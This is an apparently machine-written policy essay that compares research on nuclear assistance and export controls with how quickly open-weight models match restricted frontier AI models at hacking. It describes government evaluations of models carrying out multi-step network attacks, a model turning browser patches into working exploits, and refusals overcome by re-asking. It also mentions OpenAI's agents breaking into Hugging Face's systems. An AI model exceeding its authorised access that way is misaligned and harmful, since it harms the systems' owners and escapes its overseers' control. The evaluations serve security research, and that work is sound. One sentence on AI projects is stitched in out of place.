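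To test the first explanation, Miller used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8 per cent of assessments of countries with nuclear energy programmes, compared with 51.5 per cent for other countries. But they overestimated it in 48.1 per cent of assessments, compared with 15.2 per cent for other countries. That leaves 37 per cent correct for countries with energy programmes and 33 per cent for the rest. American analysts seem to have been more suspicious of countries with energy programmes without being much better informed about them. Miller cautions that the declassified assessments may not be representative.

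Two kinds of evidence support the second explanation. Among states pursuing weapons, those with an energy programme were under American sanctions in 29 per cent of country-years, compared with 8.9 per cent for those without one. Miller also looked at what officials said and did when a supplier threatened to stop deliveries. Taiwan expected nuclear power to provide half its electricity, using fuel that the United States controlled. At a 1977 meeting about American demands on the nuclear programme, most of the officials said Taiwan had to accept them for that reason. South Korea faced a similar American threat, and Canada refused to supply reactors unless Seoul promised not to build a reprocessing plant.

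Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Washington's threats to reduce military protection and foreign aid gave them other reasons to do so. Miller calls them easy cases for his theory because both were friendly to the United States. A hostile government might have found another supplier or accepted the loss.

France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired bombs while they had nuclear energy programmes. The American government never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other aims seemed more important. South Africa did face sanctions, but its leaders believed that opposition to apartheid would keep the sanctions in place even if they gave up the bomb. Dependence on foreign supplies restrains a government only if it expects the supplier to impose sanctions and to lift them once it complies.

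### When help gets in the way

Montgomery (2013) argued in the book chapter *Stop Helping Me* that nuclear assistance can impede nuclear programmes, whereas suppliers usually worry that their help will speed up a weapons programme. Assistance might slow a programme because engineers who receive a finished plant may never learn how to build or repair one. A project designed around foreign parts also stops when the parts are no longer supplied, and managers may waste years on a design that suits the supplier better than it suits them.

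In Sweden, for example, American help changed the direction of the nuclear programme. In the late 1940s, Swedish planners meant the energy programme to produce plutonium for weapons as a side effect. But its reactors used heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The heavy water came from the United States, and using the reactors for weapons would have violated the spirit of the agreement between the two countries. By 1963, Swedish officials had found that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense. These produced plutonium less suited to weapons, and their fuel would come from the United States, with inspections. The United States kept the fuel's price low partly to encourage this choice. Miller accepts that Sweden also had other reasons to give up the bomb.

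In this case, American officials offered Sweden a cheap technology that would produce electricity but make weapons harder to build, rather than just hoping that Swedish engineers would struggle. Suppliers can plan that kind of help, but it would be reckless to send sensitive technology to a threatened government expecting its managers to mismanage it.

Helping a country can also show the donor how capable its scientists are. In the formal model of *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, aid brings the recipient closer to a bomb but gives donors a better idea of its nuclear skill, so they can judge more accurately what else to offer it in return for restraint. The model's donors sometimes find this information worth the risk, though their aid can still cause a country to get the bomb. This is a possible reason for giving aid, but a model alone cannot show how often governments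 have acted on it.

### The same countries, counted differently

Much of the disagreement between these researchers comes from how they classify particular countries. Kroenig and Miller both classify Israel accurately, but by different criteria. Israel received reprocessing help from France and built a bomb, so it supports Kroenig's argument that sensitive assistance spreads weapons. It had no nuclear energy programme, so Miller counts it as a country that built a bomb without one.

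According to Miller, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons and signed cooperation agreements on nuclear power, but none started building a power reactor during the period Fuhrmann studied. Fuhrmann's data therefore record them as countries with agreements, while Miller's record them as countries without energy programmes. If a country's agreement came before its weapons programme, that country would make nuclear help look more dangerous in Fuhrmann's study and energy programmes look less dangerous in Miller's.

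Green thinks Miller should have counted some of these countries differently. He argues that Australia's interest in weapons was closely linked to its interest in nuclear power, and quotes an Iraqi scientist who said his government used future power stations as cover for acquiring a research reactor and reprocessing facilities. Reclassifying both would mean that twelve of the seventeen countries that pursued weapons had some connection with nuclear energy. This is a fair objection to the claim that nuclear power had nothing to do with the bomb. But the count leaves out countries that built reactors and did not pursue weapons, so it cannot show how risky an energy programme is.

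Miller's comparison also leaves out research reactors, though Fuhrmann's study would count help with building them. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in CIRUS, a research reactor it had built with Canadian and American help. The reactor produced no electricity for the public. This suggests that an AI project isn't safe just because it is small.

Miller's explanation is that suppliers have more control over energy programmes than over smaller kinds of help. A government may lose little if another country cancels a training agreement, but it may lose much of its electricity if nobody will sell it fuel. Smaller projects also attract less attention. If he is right, help can become safer as it grows, provided it also makes the recipient more dependent on a supplier that cares how the recipient uses the technology.

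The journal article *Supply to Deny* argues that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance overshadows the part nuclear supply has played in strengthening global efforts against proliferation. A supplier might make one recipient more capable of building a bomb while persuading many others to accept inspections. A study that compares countries one at a time could easily miss this tradeoff.

### Few cases, and countries that chose

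All these researchers have difficulty showing cause and effect. Weapons programmes are rare, and because they are secret, historians disagree about when some began and ended. Countries also choose whether to ask for help, and suppliers choose whether to give it, so differences between countries with and without help partly reflect what their governments wanted from the start.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to measure. One government may join because it never wanted a bomb and would like the technology on offer. Another may want a bomb but join under pressure, and inspections then stop it from building one. A third may join under leaders who mean to keep the promise, but their successors come to regret it. All three look the same in the data, though the treaty restrained only the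 second and third. Governments that want a bomb also have good reason to pretend they don't.

Of 13 statistical studies of the treaty, six found that members were less likely to pursue or acquire weapons, and seven had mixed results or found no significant link. To make the comparison fairer, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They put the annual chance of pursuing weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. These figures come from a matched sample and a different model, so they are not directly comparable with Miller's much lower rates.

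Matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured. If a leader secretly wanted a bomb, no public record would show it. CSIS judges that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. It considers the estimate the most credible available but accepts that the question may never have a firm statistical answer.

The same caution applies to Fuhrmann's work on cooperation agreements and Miller's on reactors, because neither researcher could assign nuclear technology to countries at random. Miller points out that his own conclusion could also be biased, since energy programmes would look safer than they are if suppliers had refused reactors to the countries most likely to misuse them. He found little evidence that suppliers did this often, and knew of only one country they had successfully denied, Libya, which had already started a weapons programme.

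### The kind of help and its conditions

The evidence that the type of assistance matters comes mainly from comparing separate studies. Kroenig linked help with enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs to the spread of weapons, and Brown and Kaplow found a similar link for fuel-cycle help, while Miller found no clear link for power reactors. Because these studies also differ in their methods, the contrast is suggestive but not conclusive. Fuhrmann's finding that even training raised the risk is the main evidence against a sharp line between dangerous and harmless help. It justifies continuing to monitor ordinary projects, but it is weak support for treating a cancer clinic like an enrichment plant.

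If the type of aid matters, giving less is a poor substitute for choosing carefully what to give. A government that halved its nuclear aid might do little for safety if it kept the fuel-cycle projects and cancelled the medical ones.

The evidence on conditions is more historical than statistical. Miller attributes the weak link between reactors and bombs largely to governments that feared such a link and worked to prevent it, which makes the fear partly a "self-defeating prophecy". In the 1970s the United States opposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in each case it stopped the sale at least in part or obtained stronger safeguards. From 1978 it refused nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the main group of supplier countries adopted the same rule in 1992.

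Miller's study is therefore not evidence that development aid can replace restrictions. The power reactors he studied spread while suppliers withheld other technology and inspected much of what they sold. His results suggest that, under those conditions, countries could share reactors widely without a large increase in weapons programmes. They give no reason to think the same would have happened if suppliers had sold enrichment plants to anyone who could pay.

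Conditions also left many countries with the means to build a bomb later. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. Green counts this spare capacity as a danger of nuclear power. Miller replies that a country cannot start a nuclear war with a capability it has not turned into weapons. He is right about the immediate danger, but the country could still build weapons if a later government wanted them or the supplier lost its influence.

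Hosted access to an AI model is most like a reactor that runs on imported fuel, because the supplier can cut it off. A copy of the model's weights is more like an enrichment plant, because its owner can keep using it after relations with the supplier break down. A ministry that wants AI for its clinics could get most of the benefit from hosted access, much as Sweden could get electricity without making its own fuel, but like Sweden, it would depend on a foreign government.

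Help with backups and software updates is more like nuclear medicine than fuel-cycle technology, and the nuclear record gives little reason to withhold it. A model that finds software flaws is closer to fuel-cycle technology. The software firm that keeps the hospital's records may have good reasons to want one, but supervised access would be safer than a copy the firm could keep.

Refusing to share any civilian nuclear technology is also risky. Miller warns that a country prevented from starting an energy programme may be just as likely to get a bomb secretly, with fewer foreign suppliers able to watch or influence it. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency reported that it could identify no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and thought that Iraq's chance of a bomb by the 1990s depended heavily on getting a large reactor from abroad soon. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely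 unnoticed. By the 1991 Gulf War, it had no power reactor for anyone to inspect but was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

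## Whether restrictions hold, and for how long

How much capacity-building has to achieve depends on how long restrictions last. A country has only its own defences to rely on if a restriction fails within weeks, but it can build them slowly or spend the money elsewhere if the restriction holds for decades. Governments have tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading since the 1940s, long enough to see which barriers stopped working over time. The record for AI covers only a few years, but researchers have already measured how quickly other developers catch up.

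### Centrifuges within almost anyone's reach

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the form of uranium that bombs need. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and argued that controls on technology could no longer stop their spread. MIT News' *3 Questions* puts the number of programmes at 21 and reports that Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Formerly secret American and British government studies supported his conclusion.

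Accounts of his article differ on how many countries managed this. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities had no outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) instead counts 14 that acquired centrifuges with so few people and so little technology that many or most developing countries could arguably do the same today. On either count, about two-thirds of the countries needed little that export controls could have blocked.

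Both counts include only countries that had programmes, so they leave out any government that the difficulty deterred from starting one. Kemp's evidence about the centrifuge itself is stronger because it does not depend on which countries tried to build one. The basic design dates from the 1960s, and he thinks the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, because factories and engineering tools improved almost everywhere while the centrifuge stayed much the same. The difficulty of building this design therefore slowed its spread for perhaps ten to twenty-five years, and export controls explain only part of the delay.

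Kemp would still keep some controls. Nextgov reports that he considers them useful against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, notes that controls also force a government to develop centrifuges alone and spend time fixing faults.

Restrictions are most effective against badly run governments. Kemp thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions could not manage a research programme, and that controls on technology made this weakness worse. Capacity-building that teaches a government to manage research could therefore remove one of the few obstacles that Kemp thinks still works.

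### Why most capable countries stopped

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was able to. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear risk, quotes him in the magazine Asterisk. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that now keep some ability to build a bomb, though only nine have one. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA judged that ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

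Robichaud gives four reasons why more countries did not acquire nuclear weapons. The United States promised to protect allies that gave up the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' ambitions. Supplier countries tightened their export rules. Governments that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes, such as Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. Finally, most leaders came to believe that a responsible country does without nuclear weapons, and Robichaud thinks this reason may matter most. Kemp's explanation is similar. Countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but had no urgent need for a bomb, and they valued their ties with the United States and others more than having one.

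Since the late 1970s, American sanctions have not halted nuclear weapons programmes that were already under way, but Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that they have deterred governments from starting new ones. He explains that this effect is easy to miss. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, and eight of them depend heavily on American trade and protection. If the threat of sanctions persuades those eight not to start, Washington will impose sanctions only on the other two, which have little to lose and carry on. Sanctions will appear to have failed in both cases, even though the threat deterred the other eight governments.

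The threat had to be credible. Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, describes how American officials came to fear that each new nuclear state would lead to others. The United States had been relatively permissive towards allies that wanted weapons, but it began to oppose them too. In the late 1970s it passed laws threatening to cut off support to any country seeking a bomb.

Miller supports his argument with statistics for 1950 to 2000 and the cases of South Korea and Taiwan. But the export rules and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also grew stronger in the 1970s, so it is hard to say how much sanctions contributed to the later decline in weapons programmes.

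Kemp and Miller disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Kemp doubts that withholding equipment can stop a determined government, while Miller thinks the threat of sanctions keeps many governments from starting a nuclear weapons programme. Other countries can only impose sanctions if they detect the programme, and Kemp warns that secret centrifuge plants are extremely hard to find. Export controls may help, because each attempt to buy a controlled part gives intelligence agencies a chance to detect the programme.

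Restrictions on the spread of nuclear weapons may not keep holding. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, calculates that a new nuclear power has appeared every seven years on average, though none had appeared for more than 15 years when he wrote. He doesn't expect a sudden surge, but he worries that American sanctions are becoming less effective as governments protect their economies against them and doubt that the United States will keep its side of a deal.

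Many of the pressures that restrained governments, such as the risk of losing an alliance, would not restrain a criminal gang. Pressure could still work on the few companies able to train capable models and publish the weights, or on their governments. But it would have to work quickly. Robichaud points out that the nuclear rules were weak at first and took about three decades to become strong, and AI developers catch up with one another much faster than that.

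### How far open-weight models trail

A limited release protects outsiders only until someone publishes an equivalent model. Researchers therefore measure how long the best open-weight models take to match closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

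The second figure, from May 2026, is based on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models trailed by 8 points on that index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so by that comparison the lead looks about twice as long.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Semgrep tested, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Both scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. Which comparison matters depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. If a model that scores 51 can already help a criminal, withholding one that scores 60 prevents only the additional harm that the stronger model would enable.

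In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the hacking skill of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of earlier closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the two models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

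AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. The second kind tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. One such attack took 32 steps on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, and AISI thought it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

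The simulated networks had no defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI also had fewer networks than short tasks and gives the network results less weight. When GLM-5.2 got stuck, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. They made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI tested only hacking and warns that its results do not apply to other capabilities.

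Once an open-weight model catches up, it can also be cheaper to use. One long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. It also occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by asking again.

More recent results suggest that open-weight models still lag in hacking. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put the best of them, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its own index of cyber skills. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so this does not show that the gap had widened since July. The Decoder reports that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on attack tasks. The American partner, CAISI, had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than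 the strongest closed American models.

Some harmful uses do not require the best model. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. Firefox's developers had already published the corrected code, which shows an attacker where the flaw is. The attacks covered six Firefox releases, cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. A hospital that installs updates late would be exposed for longer. Withholding Mythos Preview does not prevent these attacks, because anyone can download GLM-5.3.

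### Why catching up gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a lead in AI tends to be temporary. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips did more calculations per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer calculations.

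They express the performance a developer can buy as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where i is the money spent on computing, fₕ converts money into calculations, and fₐ converts calculations into performance. Both conversions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, which helps the developer with the largest budget too (the performance effect).

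According to the rates they cite, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the number of calculations needed for a given image-recognition score every nine months. Together, these trends would roughly halve the cost of matching a given model's performance every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then need 6.5 × log₂ 10, or about 22 months, to match what the leader can do today.

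By then, a leader that still spends ten times as much is still 22 months ahead. If costs fell faster, halving every three months, the same follower would be about ten months behind, but the leader would still reach each new capability first. Leaders have also spent more over time. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

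A lead is useful only while better performance still makes a difference. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a far larger budget can buy almost no improvement. If models that find software flaws reached a similar ceiling, followers would catch up completely. Pilz and colleagues suggest that, until then, leaders could use their stronger models to find flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They doubt this would work as well in biology, where even an excellent model might not find a cure for a biological agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design.

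Their basic calculation assumes that everyone has to train their own model. If a developer publishes its weights or has them stolen, everyone else can skip that training. The calculation is also of little use for specialised tools that never needed much computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-3. Similar tools could help design biological weapons, and restricting access to large numbers of chips would hardly delay their development.

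### What chip controls have changed

Leading Chinese developers seem to have trained their models with far less computing than leading American developers. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and about 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2. It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, roughly eleven times as many as for Kimi K2.5, and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, about 86 times as many. Epoch AI labels its estimates for both American models speculative.

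The difference in performance was much smaller. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 147 for Grok 4. The margins of error overlap. If language models had improved only as fast as the image-recognition programs, it would have taken more than two and a half years for better algorithms to make up an elevenfold difference in computing.

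Algorithms for language models may improve faster than that, or the estimate for GPT-5 may be too high. Developers can also avoid repeating much of the original work through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is relatively weak at hacking. That would make sense if the stronger model refused most hacking requests, leaving few answers to copy.

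OpenAI used only about 4.9 × 10²⁴ calculations to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, even though American export controls did not limit the company's supply of chips. Training with little computing is therefore not just a Chinese response to scarcity. The same figures could mean that the controls failed, or that Chinese engineers this efficient would have overtaken American companies if they had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. Choosing between these views would require knowing what Chinese developers would have done without controls.

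The controls were also never complete. Chinese developers obtained computing through licensed sales, smuggling and rental abroad. Unless analysts know how much, they cannot tell from the developers' training totals how much the controls held the developers back.

The present gap between the best Chinese and American developers still gives a rough upper limit on the delay so far. The Chinese developers are behind by about four months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking. If they would have caught up without controls, but not pulled ahead, the controls have delayed them by at most that much. The actual delay is probably shorter, because differences in money and experience also contribute to the gap.

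Chip controls may limit how widely a company can use a model more than they limit how good the model is. Running many copies at once takes a lot of computing power, so a developer short of chips can serve fewer customers or run fewer automated attacks. This limit could matter in a contest between states, but much less against a gang that needs only a few copies.

### How many months, and for what

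A developer that withholds a model can expect an open-weight model to match its general ability score in about three or four months. The best-supported range for hacking is four to seven months. At that pace, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, at hacking between August and November of that year.

Open-weight models could take longer to match Mythos Preview. AISI says its range does not predict whether they will repeat the most recent advances, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Kimi K3's weak results also suggest a longer wait. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, or eight to fourteen months after the April announcement. A wait of a year would therefore not be surprising, but a ministry that counted on it would be taking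 a considerable risk.

Withholding a model delays criminals only until another company matches it or somebody steals the weights first. It does not slow the companies trying to match it. A gang without powerful computers may have to wait longer, though probably not much longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

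These figures should not be used for biology, because they measure lags in general ability and hacking, and a dangerous biological tool might be small enough for many laboratories to train. The delay in biology could be longer than in hacking, because making a pathogen also takes laboratory skill, but there could be no delay if the tool is already public.

The estimates also depend on a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, that choose to publish their weights. The lag could grow by months without any new export control if Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek kept their next models private, and it would vanish the day a leading American company published its best model. American policy had done little about this risk. The White House set up a voluntary review of cyber risks for certain closed models, but it did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier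 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Some defenders also benefit when the wait ends. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The firm that wrote the hospital's records program will get a tool like Mythos Preview only when somebody publishes one, so it will have to start looking for flaws on the same day as the criminals.

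## Whether exclusion drives countries to rival suppliers

A restriction can also fail because another supplier decides to sell. Critics say this makes exclusive blocs self-defeating, because an excluded country can buy from the bloc's rival, which may scrutinize buyers less. The bloc then loses both the sale and any say in how the buyer uses what it bought.

Exclusion drives a country to a rival supplier only if the rival has a good enough product and a reason to sell it, and the country buys it. Even then, the restriction may still partly work, because the rival may also refuse to sell the most dangerous items.

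### A contest to share nuclear technology

Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, explain Atoms for Peace as part of a contest with the Soviet Union, though President Eisenhower presented it as a way to bring the benefits of nuclear energy to the world. Each superpower led a group of allies and weaker client states and wanted to look like the better leader. Soviet attempts to shame the United States pushed it into offering nuclear technology, which it hoped would keep its clients loyal and attract new ones. The Soviet Union then tried to outdo it with its own sharing programme.

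France and China were among the countries that received nuclear technology in this period, and both had tested a bomb by 1964. According to Colgan and Miller, the superpowers came to see sharing as a risk to their own dominance and cooperated on the IAEA to limit that risk. Their rivalry thus ended American secrecy within about a decade, but they then agreed to limits on sharing.

Colgan and Miller describe their case study as a test of whether this explanation is plausible. Eisenhower said publicly that nuclear knowledge would spread whatever the United States did. If he believed this, he had a reason to share even without Soviet criticism. So rivalry probably sped up the change, but it may not have been necessary.

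Suppliers kept competing for nuclear customers after the 1950s. The United States dominated the civilian market in the 1960s, but Moscow caught up and overtook it after the Cold War, according to *The Rise of the Autocratic Nuclear Marketplace* (2022). American allies competed too. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, examines why France, Canada and West Germany exported sensitive nuclear technology to Asia in the 1970s, when the danger of spreading weapons was becoming clearer. A bloc's own members can therefore export the technology it is trying to restrict, although the United States could at least press an ally to cancel a sale or add safeguards, as it often did in those years.

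### A treaty that promises exchange

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or keep biological weapons. Under Article X they also agree to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology as fully as possible, and to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. In 1985, mostly rich countries formed the Australia Group to coordinate their export licences for chemicals that could help make weapons. They later added microbes, toxins and laboratory equipment.

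Many developing countries, notably Iran, have complained for decades that these controls break the promise in Article X. They renounced the same weapons as the treaty's other members, yet the Australia Group, an informal club they do not belong to, coordinates the rules on whether a vaccine maker in their country may buy a large fermenter. The group's members reply that Article III of the treaty forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and that they use licensing to comply. They add that they refuse few applications.

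Both sides can cite the text, which does not specify who decides when the two articles conflict. This was one of several disagreements among governments negotiating inspections for the convention. Those talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has no inspectors.

Resentment alone is weak evidence that exclusion drives countries to another supplier. A government can publicly denounce a licensing system and still apply for a licence, because the best equipment comes from the countries that run the system. It can also ask to join, and India, long a leading voice among developing countries, joined the Australia Group in 2018. In biology, exclusion may have hurt cooperation with the countries that supported it more than it hurt their sales.

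### Armed drones

Armed drones are the best evidence for the critics. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987, the United States agreed not to export, in most circumstances, systems that could carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. Governments wrote the rule to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, but it also covered large drones, because most drones at the time flew one way, like a missile. China never joined, but it says it follows the guidelines and that the drones it exports fall just below the limits.

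Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, collected data on which countries pursued and obtained armed drones each year from 1994 to 2019. Through 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference to either. From 2011, after China began exporting armed drones, non-democracies became significantly more likely than democracies both to seek them and to get them. The researchers attribute this to a change in supply that helped non-democracies more than democracies. They also found that countries seeking status, as well as those facing security threats such as terrorism, were more likely to want armed drones.

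*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a 2020 article by the same researchers published in Al Majalla, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Eighteen more countries obtained them by the end of 2019, and 11 of these bought from China. Nine of the 11 were not democracies in the year they first acquired the drones. The United States exported armed drones only to France in that period.

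Chinese drones dominated the export market although American ones were technically superior, according to *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute. The customers included Iraq, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which were close American defence partners, according to The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021). Since these governments were willing to deal with the United States in other ways, they seem to have bought from China because Washington would not sell them drones.

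Some buyers may have preferred China anyway. A 2015 American policy required customers to obey international law and not to use drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. China imposed fewer conditions. A government that meant to use drones against its opponents might have bought Chinese ones even if the United States had been willing to sell. It is hard to tell from the data which buyers Washington refused and which disliked its terms. A looser export rule would win back the second group only if Washington also dropped the conditions.

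Losing sales also changed American policy. In 2018 the Trump administration relaxed its drone export rules after a Chinese bid beat the American manufacturer General Atomics to a sale in the United Arab Emirates, according to Inkstick's *Unmanned and Uncontrolled*. In July 2020 it reinterpreted the 1987 limits to make drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour easier to export, and it then notified Congress of sales to Taiwan and the Emirates. Horowitz and his co-authors expected the change to reduce the advantage of non-democracies but speed up the spread of drones overall. As with reactors, American officials moved from trying to limit the number of owners to competing for customers.

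This doesn't mean that American restraint produced more armed drones than free trade would have. If the United States had sold its better models to anyone who asked, there might have been 25 new owners instead of 18. China's exports were also modest. Penn Global's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites a count of 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries over a decade, or about 14 each. Once China was selling, American restraint clearly changed who got armed drones and whose conditions came with them. The restraint had lasted until then because few other countries were exporting.

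### Who was allowed to use Mythos Preview

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 created a similar division between insiders and outsiders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, all American, including Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip designer Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may copy and much of the world runs on.

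OpenAI ran a parallel scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, OpenAI vetted security researchers and organisations and gave them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, so that they could hunt for flaws and study malicious code. OpenAI admitted more partners than Anthropic did, and Chatham House reported that OpenAI had decided to include the European Commission.

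Anthropic did not choose its partners entirely alone. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* said the Trump administration was reportedly fighting a plan to add another 70 organisations. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* cited a New York Times report that a Chinese think tank had pressed Anthropic's staff in Singapore to give China access, and that this had alarmed White House officials.

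On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government, Anthropic expanded Mythos access to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic would not name the countries, but *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, in the Financial Times, listed 14 of them, citing an unnamed source: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Britain's AI Security Institute already had access. The newspaper also named NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the payments network Swift among the new users. India is the only one of the 14 countries that is not rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

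Countries off the list still got some protection because, according to Anthropic, most of the new organisations provide critical infrastructure to many other countries. A bank in Nairobi that sends payments through Swift is safer if Swift repairs its software, much as the hospital benefits from repairs to its operating system.

Anthropic widened access again in August, when it began offering the abilities of Mythos 5, the successor model, through cybersecurity companies and set up a $35 million fund of free credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it replaced its invitation lists with an application system. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers. The lowest is open to applications from companies and individuals and covers defensive work such as checking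 whether a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two days. The middle tier is for organisations that carry out authorised test attacks. The highest covers tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant for it together with the US government.

The small firm that wrote the hospital's records program could therefore apply in October to use a Mythos model on its own code, six months after the launch partners began. It would need business registration, a paid account and some basic security controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) for the newest version, down from $25 for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic approves firms like this one in practice, the exclusion that began in April will have lasted about as long as open-weight models lag in hacking, which is four to seven months.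 A defender with an approved account would have little reason to look for a Chinese supplier.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that blocked or diverted risky requests. Three days later the Commerce Department issued its order against foreign access, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

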